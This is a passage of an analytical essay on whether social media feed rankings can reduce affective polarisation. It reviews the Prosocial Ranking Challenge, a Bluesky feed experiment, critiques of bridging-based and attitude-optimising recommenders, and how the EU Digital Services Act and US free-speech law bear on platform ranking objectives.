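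"Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the posts in a feed. It used the language model GPT-4o to find replacements that contradicted expectations about the parties, such as a report that Texas produces more solar power than California or a prominent conservative praising a Democrat. It also used the model to find posts that users would probably disagree with from sources they usually agreed with, and the reverse. Filters removed outrage, conspiracy theories and strongly partisan posts.

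"Diverse Approval" came closest to bridging-based ranking. It replaced posts about politics and social issues with others predicted to appeal to supporters of both parties. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, rated from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post. A post needed a rating of at least 3 for both. The researchers did not systematically check these ratings against the views of real Democrats and Republicans.

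"Add News" inserted stories from 95 reliable news outlets into people's feeds, up to 15% of a person's daily posts. Half of the stories in the pool came from moderate outlets, a quarter from left-leaning ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. The ranking then picked stories similar to what the person already saw, without preserving this political balance, so some people may have received a selection more one-sided than the pool.

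### What the rankings changed

The main measure was an index of affective polarisation, which combined the thermometer gap with how comfortable people felt about having friends in each party. The table shows each ranking's effect on that index and on an index of user experience, both in standard deviations, and on minutes of active use per day. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

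| Ranking | Affective polarisation | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
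| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The polarisation index fell by 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankings. The thermometer gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees, though this result alone was significant only at the 10% level. About half of the fall in the index seems to have come from warmer feelings towards the other party and half from cooler feelings towards one's own, but neither change was statistically significant separately. If the thermometer ratings followed the same pattern, the other party's rating rose by only about 0.7 degrees, compared with 2.1 degrees in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. Whether cooler feelings towards one's own party count as progress depends on the aim.

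The rankings had no significant effect on empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. Even Add News did not improve knowledge. Stray and colleagues do report a small increase in general social trust. They describe the survey's scale as running from 0 ("Most people can be trusted") to 100 ("You can't be too careful"), so the result is an increase in trust only if they reversed the answers before analysing them.

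The user-experience index was based on whether people said they had recently made meaningful connections, learned something useful, been negatively affected or seen content they thought bad for the world. It fell most with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both put posts from unfamiliar sources into people's feeds, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts the platform had chosen for them. Add News had one of the largest effects on polarisation but lowered the index the most. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation by about as much without significantly lowering the index.

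The results for Diverse Approval are disappointing for bridging-based ranking. It had the smallest effect on polarisation and cut time on X by about a sixth. But its ratings were a language model's estimates of what average partisans would approve of, so a version that used real approval from both sides might do better.

### More time on X?

Participants spent 0.32 minutes more per day on X, an increase of about a tenth on the roughly three minutes a day they spent there in their browsers. This attracted attention because it suggests that a platform could reduce polarisation and benefit from doing so. Stray and colleagues infer that platforms have not found the best available trade-off between their own interests and society's.

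But the pooled figures for time probably do not describe all five rankings. They are almost identical on all three platforms to the figures for the two bridging rankings alone, although the other three rankings had different effects. A plain average of the five estimates is −0.29 minutes for Facebook, +0.13 for X and −0.12 for Reddit.

The likely reason is the statistical model, which compares people on the same date who are the same number of days from the start of their treatment. The researchers gave most of the control group the earliest start date, in September, which only the two bridging rankings shared. The other three rankings began in October, so the pooled calculation had few control participants to compare them with. The estimates for individual rankings avoid this problem because the researchers adjusted the control group's start date for each one.

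Those estimates still show significant increases on X for two rankings, so a narrower version of the finding holds. Nobody knows why time rose on X and fell on Facebook. The extension recorded only browser use, so it could not detect people switching between their computers and phones.

### How reliable is the fall in polarisation?

Stray and colleagues preregistered ten primary outcomes. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The paper describes no correction for testing multiple outcomes. The strictest common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it from 0.05 to 0.005. The decline in user experience (p ≈ 0.002) would still be significant at that threshold, but the fall in polarisation (p ≈ 0.02) would not.

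That correction may be too harsh, because reducing polarisation was the project's purpose, not one of ten equal possibilities. All five estimates also point the same way, though this is weaker support than five separate experiments would provide, because every ranking was compared with the same control group. If that group became unusually polarised by chance, all five rankings would look effective.

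The researchers had planned in advance to pool the rankings, which made the test more sensitive. The pooled result shows whether well-informed redesigns reduce polarisation on average, but not which redesign works best. The differences between the rankings are small enough to be due to chance, so the larger effect of Add News (−0.044, compared with −0.015 for Uprank Bridging) is not a good reason for a platform to choose it.

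Many people also dropped out.

| Stage | People |
| --- | --- |
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Kept it for at least a week and completed a survey | 9,386 |
| Answered the pre-election survey | 5,700 |
| Answered the final survey in January | 3,739 |

The first drop in participation does not bias the comparison between rankings, because it happened in the first week and everyone kept their usual feed for at least the first 14 days. It does make the sample less typical, since few people will keep a research tool in their browser for months.

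Later dropouts are more worrying because the new rankings could have caused them. If the most hostile partisans disliked the calmer feeds and left, polarisation would appear to fall even though nobody had changed their mind. The researchers found that all groups answered the later surveys at nearly the same rate. People whose characteristics made them likely to drop out were also no more likely to do so with the new rankings than with the old. These characteristics included how polarised people were at the start, so selective dropout is an unlikely explanation, though still a possible one.

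The result may also depend on participants who used X. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the rankings changed, the fall in polarisation shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. Excluding them halved the sample, so the weaker result could be due to chance, but there is still little direct evidence that the rankings reduce polarisation among people who use only Facebook or Reddit.

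The experiment ran for nearly six months, but by the final survey the bridging rankings had been running for only about four months and the others for about three, or slightly less on Facebook. According to Stray and colleagues, people usually take about three months to adjust to a changed feed.

### Small compared with what?

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combines 25 studies of 77 treatments meant to reduce hostility between the parties. The average treatment shifted feelings by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, more than three times the 1.5-point shift in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. But the average treatment's effects disappeared within two weeks. Holliday and colleagues conclude that such treatments are "not, on their own, a scalable solution" (quoted in Keskintürk's *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity*, 2025).

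Changing a feed might avoid both problems. A platform can change the ranking for everyone at once and leave it in place, so the effect does not need to outlast the treatment. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* calls the effects of such a change "permanent, and potentially compounding". However, the experiment found only a small effect after three or four months, and did not test whether the effect would last for years or grow.

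Researchers often convert these effects into years of rising polarisation. Stray and colleagues say the American thermometer gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so 1.5 points would reverse about two and a half years of growth. This conversion makes small effects sound impressive, since 1.5 points is under 4% of the average gap of 40 points. The result also varies with the estimate of growth. Levy reports that the gap grew by between 3.8 and 10.5 points from 1996 to 2016, depending on which survey respondents are included, which would make 1.5 points equal to between about three and nearly eight years of growth.

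The result is also compatible with the earlier Meta experiments on Facebook, which found no effect. Stray thinks they found none because they tested different changes, such as chronological feeds. That may be right, but Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, over four times the size of this one. The feed changes in both projects could therefore have affected polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations.

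### Would the effect be larger across a whole platform?

Stray and colleagues expect that a platform would have a larger effect than their extension did, for three reasons. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. People who become less polarised share less polarising content, which would benefit their friends. And politicians, journalists and other creators would adapt their posts to a ranking that rewarded constructive ones.

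The first reason is the easiest to examine. Participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms in their browsers. If half of someone's use was on a phone and the effect grew in proportion to exposure, changing both feeds would double the effect to about 3 points. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment allows a rough check, because its participants spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X in a browser. That is about five times as long, and their warmth towards the other party rose by about three times as much. This is consistent with more exposure having a larger effect, but the two experiments also used different rankings, and one treatment lasted a week.

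Martin Saveski, who worked on both experiments, told Makin of *Scientific American* that a version of the extension for phone apps would be "technically more difficult" but that the team was exploring it.

The other two reasons concern effects that spread from person to person, which neither this experiment nor the earlier ones on Facebook and X could measure. Stray and colleagues offer some evidence for the second, citing research suggesting that less polarised users like and share less polarising content. The third could be the most important, though creators might also game such a ranking, for example by adding a personal story and a few respectful phrases to the same attacks.

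Changing the feed for every user could cause other problems too. Challenging Stereotypes drew its replacement posts from about 650 accounts, pages and forums, and Diverse Approval also relied on a selected list. If every user received posts from the same few hundred sources, those sources would gain a great deal of influence, and the variety of posts seen across all users might fall. Users who found the new feed worse might also switch platforms, which participants had less reason to do while the researchers were paying them.

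Sean Westwood, who co-wrote *Why Depolarization is Hard*, doubts that changing individuals is enough. In Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), Westwood said that any such effort faces "a powerful, unending tide" as long as politics and the media reward outrage. Stray and colleagues answer that a platform's ranking also rewards outrage, so changing it addresses a cause. Both could be right, because a new ranking on X would not change what wins primary elections or television audiences.

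### A custom feed on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network, lets anyone build a feed for its users, so researchers can test feeds without an extension. Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, ran their own complete recommender there. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), they recruited 2,000 American Bluesky users and assigned each to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed was chronological and another ranked posts by predicted engagement. The third, called "diversified extremity", started from predicted engagement but ranked constructive political posts higher and toxic ones lower. It also lowered the rank of political posts by anyone who had posted more than five times in a day,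 which about 1% of users do.

A pilot version made only a small adjustment. It multiplied the natural logarithm of a post's likes by 0.965 if the post was wholly toxic or by 1.02 if it was wholly constructive. A wholly toxic post with 1,000 likes would score 6.91 × 0.965 = 6.67, and a wholly constructive post would need about 690 likes to match it. Even so, when the researchers applied this to a week of real posts, the toxic share of the top 250 fell from 4.3% to 2.8% and the constructive share rose from 0.9% to 2.0%.

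In the experiment, the engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. People who used the engagement-based feed came to see their own network as more hostile to the other party. The diversified feed consistently contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

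These results support the idea that a calmer feed need not annoy its users, but they are weaker evidence about polarisation. The main survey questions were about what participants thought other people felt, and participants' own dislike of the other party was only an exploratory measure. Because the experiment required people to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, it could not show whether people would use a calmer feed less if they were free to leave. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply to a platform where the two parties meet more often.

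### Platforms' own tests

Platforms could run much larger experiments than any of these, but they have disclosed very little. Stray and colleagues cite a leaked document showing that Meta once used approval from diverse groups of users as a signal when it ranked comments, but they give no results. The figures that companies have volunteered, such as YouTube's 70% fall in watch time from certain recommendations and Nikita Bier's claim about ragebait on X, concern what people saw or watched. None measures how users felt about the other party.

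The next public test will probably come from outside the large companies. Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building GreenEarth, a set of open-source tools that will let people on Bluesky and related apps choose or create feeds of this kind. But its users will have chosen a calmer feed, and most of the people they follow will still be writing for other feeds.

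## Should platforms pursue these objectives, and who should decide?

Platforms can make feeds slightly less hostile, but critics dispute that they should. Some consider polarisation the wrong target, some doubt that reducing it protects democracy, and others object to companies steering what people feel or read. These objections are strongest against objectives that reward changes of opinion, and weaker against ones that only limit hostile content. People also disagree about who should choose the objective. As of late 2026, neither European nor American law explicitly requires platforms to reduce polarisation.

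### Division can come from demands for equality

In *A review and provocation*, Kreiss and McGregor (2023) argue that research on polarisation usually overlooks inequality. When a group with little power demands equal treatment, people who benefit from the existing order often resist, and hostility grows on both sides. A measure of hostility doesn't show whether people are fighting for equal rights or against them.

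Suppose a country bars a minority from certain jobs and hardly anyone protests. The majority and the minority each rate their own group at 70 on the feeling thermometer and the other group at 55, a gap of 15. A protest movement then forms and the gap grows to 40. A recommender that minimised the gap might learn to hide the movement's posts. If the gap fell back to 15, the recommender would have succeeded by its own measure, but the minority would still be barred from the jobs.

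Kreiss and McGregor's main example is Black Lives Matter, which organised largely on social media. Since the movement began in 2013, white Democrats and white Republicans have moved further apart on a standard measure of racial resentment, mostly because white Democrats' attitudes towards Black people have become more favourable. Kreiss and McGregor consider this polarisation good for democracy. They accept that polarisation becomes a problem when groups stop tolerating each other or lose faith in fair elections, but would rather platforms aimed for democracy than social cohesion.

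Supporters of depolarisation reply that they want to change how people engage in conflict, not end it. Hendrix quotes Stray's aim as "moving towards more constructive conflict". Stray accepts that social media does not seem to be a main cause of polarisation at the country level, but thinks recommenders could still help reduce it.

How well this reply works depends on what a ranking penalises. One of the rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge lowered posts partly for moral outrage, which protest movements often use to win support. That ranking could demote an angry post about a police killing even if the post insulted nobody. The eight features in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, such as support for partisan violence, would probably affect such a post less. Kreiss and McGregor's objection is therefore much stronger against the ranking that penalises outrage. Before using a classifier,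 a platform could test for this problem by checking how the classifier scores posts from civil rights groups.

### Bridging might reward softer opinions

Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, makes a related objection to bridging-based ranking. Clyde worries that maximising approval across a divide will favour softened views and silence others, and asks whether climate campaigners should have to tone down their warnings.

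The multiplication rule from an earlier section can rank a milder message above a more accurate one. Suppose 70% of left-wing users and 30% of right-wing users approve of a blunt warning about the climate, while 55% and 45% approve of a milder version. If the groups are the same size, both versions have an average approval of 50%. But multiplying the two groups' approval rates gives 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the blunt version and 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.25 for the milder one, so the milder version ranks higher even if the blunt one is more accurate.

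Clyde also compares bridging with deliberative mini-publics, in which a varied sample of citizens discusses an issue for a few days with a moderator and experts. These meetings tend to reduce polarisation, but Clyde argues that their value lies in participants leaving with opinions they have thought through and can endorse, whether or not they agree with each other. An algorithm that picks agreeable posts does not take its users through that process.

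That is a good reason not to call a bridging feed a deliberation, but it doesn't show that the feed is worse than current ones. Clyde accepts that engagement-based and chronological feeds also promote values that are bad for democracy. The worry about softened opinions applies mainly when bridging dominates the ranking. If bridging is one modest term among several, the blunt warning can still rank highly because many people share it or it comes from a reliable source.

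### Does less hostility protect democracy?

Many researchers want to reduce affective polarisation because they think it makes people more willing to break democratic rules when this helps their side. *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms* (Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues, 2021) links it to weaker support for constitutional protections such as checks and balances. But people who dislike their opponents may differ from others in many ways, so this link does not show that reducing the dislike would strengthen that support.

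Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability*, ran five experiments with 12,341 participants to test whether feelings about the parties affect political choices. They changed how Americans felt about the two parties, then measured outcomes such as support for democratic norms and reactions to information about participants' own representatives in Congress. They found no evidence that warmer feelings changed these outcomes. Kreiss and McGregor cite another study that reduced polarisation without changing anti-democratic attitudes.

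Researchers came to the opposite conclusion in a 2026 experiment in nine democracies. According to the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous*, they told a third of participants that people across political divides often have a lot in common, then asked them to name at least three similarities. This reduced polarisation by 3 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. Participants also became less willing to discriminate against political opponents, more willing to compromise and more supportive of democratic principles.

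The exercise had no effect in the United States. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, suggested that American polarisation may be too high for an experiment to reduce, which would mean that studies there cannot test its consequences. His suggestion doesn't explain Broockman and colleagues' result, because they did change Americans' feelings. It also conflicts with the experiments on X, which changed those feelings by about two degrees.

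The nine-country experiment also has a weakness, because listing things they have in common with opponents might make people more tolerant directly, rather than through the change in their feelings about parties. If so, a feed that raised thermometer ratings in some other way might not have the same benefits. The disagreement may also reflect real differences between countries, since a voter with several parties to choose from can punish their own party without helping the one they like least.

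There is therefore only weak evidence that improving thermometer scores on an American platform would protect democracy. This is consistent with the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, whose rankings did not significantly reduce support for partisan violence. A platform that wants to protect democratic norms should measure them directly. It could still have other reasons to reduce hostility, for example because people find it unpleasant or because it damages friendships.

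### Is it manipulation?

A recommender rewarded for changing people's attitudes is pushed towards whatever changes them most. Suppose an accurate report about the other party's voters would make a user feel one degree warmer towards them, and an invented story about one of those voters rescuing a child would make the user feel three degrees warmer. A system that maximised warmth would show the invented story. It might also learn which users respond to stories about soldiers and which to stories about sick children. If a party really had tried to overturn an election, the same objective would favour hiding the news.

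An objective defined on exposure gives the system no incentive to change users' feelings. If a platform lowers posts that contain threats, its ranking scores the same whether or not anyone's feelings change. The designers may hope that they will, but the system does not search for the most effective way to persuade each user. The rule would also still work if the platform published it, which makes it much less like manipulation than a technique that works only while people are unaware of it.

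The line is less clear in practice, because engineers who test five content rules and keep the one that most improves thermometer ratings are also selecting for changes in attitude. But they are choosing among five published rules that apply to everyone, whereas a system trained on attitudes could choose among thousands of posts for each user every day. The more options a system can search, and the more closely it fits them to one person, the more likely it is to find something that works by exploiting that person.

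Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop with 40 researchers, platform staff and others, suggests paying users to answer questions as often as once a day. A platform could then use reinforcement learning to find out what makes their answers more positive. This seems fairly harmless if the question is whether a feed was worth someone's time, but it amounts to automated political persuasion if the question is how warmly they feel towards Republicans.

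Torrens and Carrasco-Farré dispute the claim, sometimes made by platforms, that engagement-based ranking is a neutral alternative that only reflects what people want. People tend to be drawn to stronger expressions of their own group's identity, and in research described in Esade's *Why algorithms may be making political polarization worse than we think*, they argue that recommenders organise and repeat this tendency on a large scale. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is more direct evidence, since switching on X's ranking moved people's opinions to the right.

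A chronological feed is not neutral. An account that posts 40 times a day gets 20 times as many places in the feed as one that posts twice. Every ranking influences people, so influence alone is not a reason to reject a social objective. A company that keeps a ranking it knows increases hostility has also made a choice. But accepting a side effect is different from building a system that is rewarded for changing people's minds, and building such a system needs a much stronger justification.

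### Variety that people did not ask for

A platform with a diversity objective recommends items that people would not otherwise have chosen. If it does this for their own good, it is being paternalistic. A reader who wants only cricket news might reasonably object to a company deciding that they need more politics.

Hostility is different because it affects other people. A user may enjoy posts that describe their neighbours as traitors, but the neighbours also have an interest in what that user reads. Ranking such posts lower to protect the neighbours is not paternalism, although it still limits what the user sees, and the protection has to justify that limit. Some arguments for diversity also do not depend on knowing what is best for the reader. Sunstein's case for shared experiences, for example, rests partly on what citizens owe each other.

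It is hard to tell which feed users want. In September 2026, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reported that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users of social media, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones. Yet about three-quarters of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study were using X's algorithmic feed when they enrolled, although the chronological one was available.

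Some people probably stay on the ranked feed because it is the default, and some may not know there is another. Others may say they prefer a chronological feed because it sounds fairer, but find it dull when they use it. The heaviest users could favour algorithms because they work well for them, or because people who dislike ranked feeds use social media less. The poll results don't show which of these explanations are correct.

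A platform that followed its users' stated wishes could make their feeds less diverse. Facebook's chronological feed in 2020 and Milli and colleagues' ranking by stated preference both showed people less from the other political side. A preference for chronological feeds therefore doesn't mean that people want more variety.

A reasonable compromise is for platforms to add some variety by default, tell users about it and let them switch it off. The cricket fan can then opt out of politics, and people who never think about the setting will still see some political content.

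### The platform or the user

Platforms currently choose their own ranking objectives. They have the data, can test changes on millions of people and can correct a mistake within hours. But they profit from engagement, and nobody outside the company has to approve their decisions. An owner with strong political views could change the definition of a "divisive" post as easily as X changes its ranking weights.

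Letting users choose their feeds avoids imposing one company's values on everyone. Partnership on AI's workshop proposed a marketplace of feeds, where someone might choose a news feed designed by the BBC or a health feed designed by a doctor. Bluesky already lets users choose feeds in this way. Choice would also help with Kreiss and McGregor's disagreement with supporters of depolarisation, because an activist and a person tired of arguments could use different feeds.

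However, workshop participants who ran recommenders said that only one or two per cent of their users ever adjusted such controls. Better controls, such as ones that preview how the feed would change, might attract more users. But even if use rose tenfold, most people would keep the default, so someone would still have to choose it. A 2018 study on the workshop's reading list also found that users appreciate controls even when the controls do nothing, so user satisfaction does not prove that a control works.

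Leaving the choice to individual users works especially poorly when the aim is to change a whole population. Suppose 2% of users choose a calmer feed, and it narrows their thermometer gap by 1.5 points, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The average gap across all users would fall by 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03 points. The true effect might be smaller, because the people who choose a calmer feed are probably not the most hostile. Users also have little reason to switch for the sake of society, since most of the benefit from a less hostile public debate would go to others and depend on what others chose.

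### Panels and governments

A representative panel could set the default instead, but not every proposed panel would have that power. Partnership on AI's workshop proposed paying a panel of users for regular feedback. The platform would learn how people feel about a feed but would still decide what to do about it. A mini-public of the kind Clyde describes could make the decision itself. Clyde presents mini-publics as a contrast to algorithms, but they could also be used to govern them.

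A mini-public would suit questions that data cannot settle. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding news reduced polarisation but worsened people's experience of their feeds. Experts can estimate both effects, but how much enjoyment to give up for a less hostile society is a question of values. A panel could decide the general trade-off once a year and leave engineers to adjust the weights within it.

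If a random panel of 100 people decided whether a platform should pursue these objectives, it would include about five members of a minority that makes up 5% of the population, and the other 95 might find that minority's protests divisive. The platform would also choose the questions and the experts unless an independent body chose them, and it could ignore the panel's answers unless it had agreed to be bound by them. A platform with users in a hundred countries would need many panels, or would have to apply one country's judgement to the rest.

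Governments can bind every large platform at once, so no company loses users to a competitor by acting first. Elected governments also have a better claim than companies to make decisions for a whole society. But governments are involved in the conflicts themselves, and a ruling party that could define "divisive" content could use that power against the opposition. Kreiss and McGregor's example of a protest movement would then be more worrying. This is a strong reason for laws to regulate how platforms make and explain their decisions, rather than which objective their ranking pursues.

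### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) mostly takes that approach. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, which Peers (2026) defines as those that 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use every month. The European Commission designates these services and enforces the rules against them. Its list includes Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and, since August 2026, Reddit. Spotify, Netflix and Bluesky are not on the list, so the strictest rules do not cover some of the services that have produced the best evidence on consumption diversity and custom feeds.

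Four parts of the Act matter most for recommenders.

Article 27, which applies to online platforms more generally, requires them to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommenders and any options for changing them, according to the DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*. Freshfields' *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA* notes that they need not list every parameter or reveal how they weight each one. A platform could therefore comply by saying that replies count more than likes, without saying how much more. X's published weights go further than Article 27 requires.

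Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests. This version need not be chronological or the default. A list of the day's most-replied-to posts would qualify if it were the same for everyone, though it might be full of arguments. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, complained in March that YouTube made its version counter-intuitive and difficult to reach.

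Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Platforms must take the design of their recommenders into account when they do this (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Polarisation is not a listed risk, but a regulator could treat severe polarisation as harm to civic discourse. The law doesn't specify how to measure such harm, so a platform could choose whichever measure makes it look best, such as an isolation index based only on who uses its service.

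Platforms assess these risks themselves, which is a serious weakness. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X did not assess Grok, its built-in chatbot, in any of its three annual reports. In late 2025 and early 2026, users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse with Grok. X had rated the spread of such material as low risk in one of the reports. If X could underestimate a risk involving plainly illegal content, its assessment of something as contested as civic discourse deserves little trust without outside checks.

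Article 40 provides one such check by giving approved researchers access to platforms' data so they can study systemic risks. legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement* explains that Ireland's media regulator vets applicants in Ireland, where Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube all have their EU bases. This access could give researchers the exposure data they usually lack, but it does not let them change anyone's feed.

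### Enforcement in late 2026

By 6 November 2026, the European Commission had listed only one fine against a social network, €120 million for X in December 2025. It had also fined two shopping platforms, Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). *EUがXにDSA史上初の制裁金1億2000万ユーロを科した* ("The EU fines X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA"), a page on the Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, lists the grounds for X's fine as misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and barring researchers from public data. None of these grounds concerned how X ranks posts.

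The cases that do concern recommenders or feed design are unfinished.

| Date in 2026 | Service | Stage | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 January | X | Investigation extended | How X manages its recommender's risks |
| 6 February | TikTok | Preliminary findings | Addictive design, including infinite scroll |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary findings | Addictive design, including personalised recommendations |
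| 6 November | TikTok | Preliminary findings | Repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image |

The X investigation is the most relevant to polarisation. It covers the effects of X's switch to a Grok-based recommender, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. The November case against TikTok concerns rabbit holes, but the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes harm to mental health, not to politics. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that TikTok called those findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

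The maximum penalty is 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, and 6% of that is about $11 billion. But Vergnolle describes intense American pressure on the EU to enforce the Act less strictly, and the American government has said it will join X's attempt to overturn its fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

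### American free-speech law

In the United States, the First Amendment makes it hard for the government to dictate a ranking objective. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms moderate content. The majority wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not interfere merely to produce a better balance of views. A law that made Facebook fill a quarter of every user's political feed with opposing opinions would therefore probably be unconstitutional.

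Transparency rules may be more likely to survive a legal challenge, but they can also be struck down. Later in 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism. An American version of the DSA's risk assessments could face a similar challenge if it required companies to give their opinions on divisive speech.

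The same protection makes it easier for a platform to adopt a social objective voluntarily. If Facebook decided to rank posts that support political violence lower, the government would struggle to stop it. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the First Amendment equally protects feeds based only on users' behaviour, without any content standards set by the platform. A platform that ranks purely by predicted engagement might therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that deliberately favours civil or varied content.
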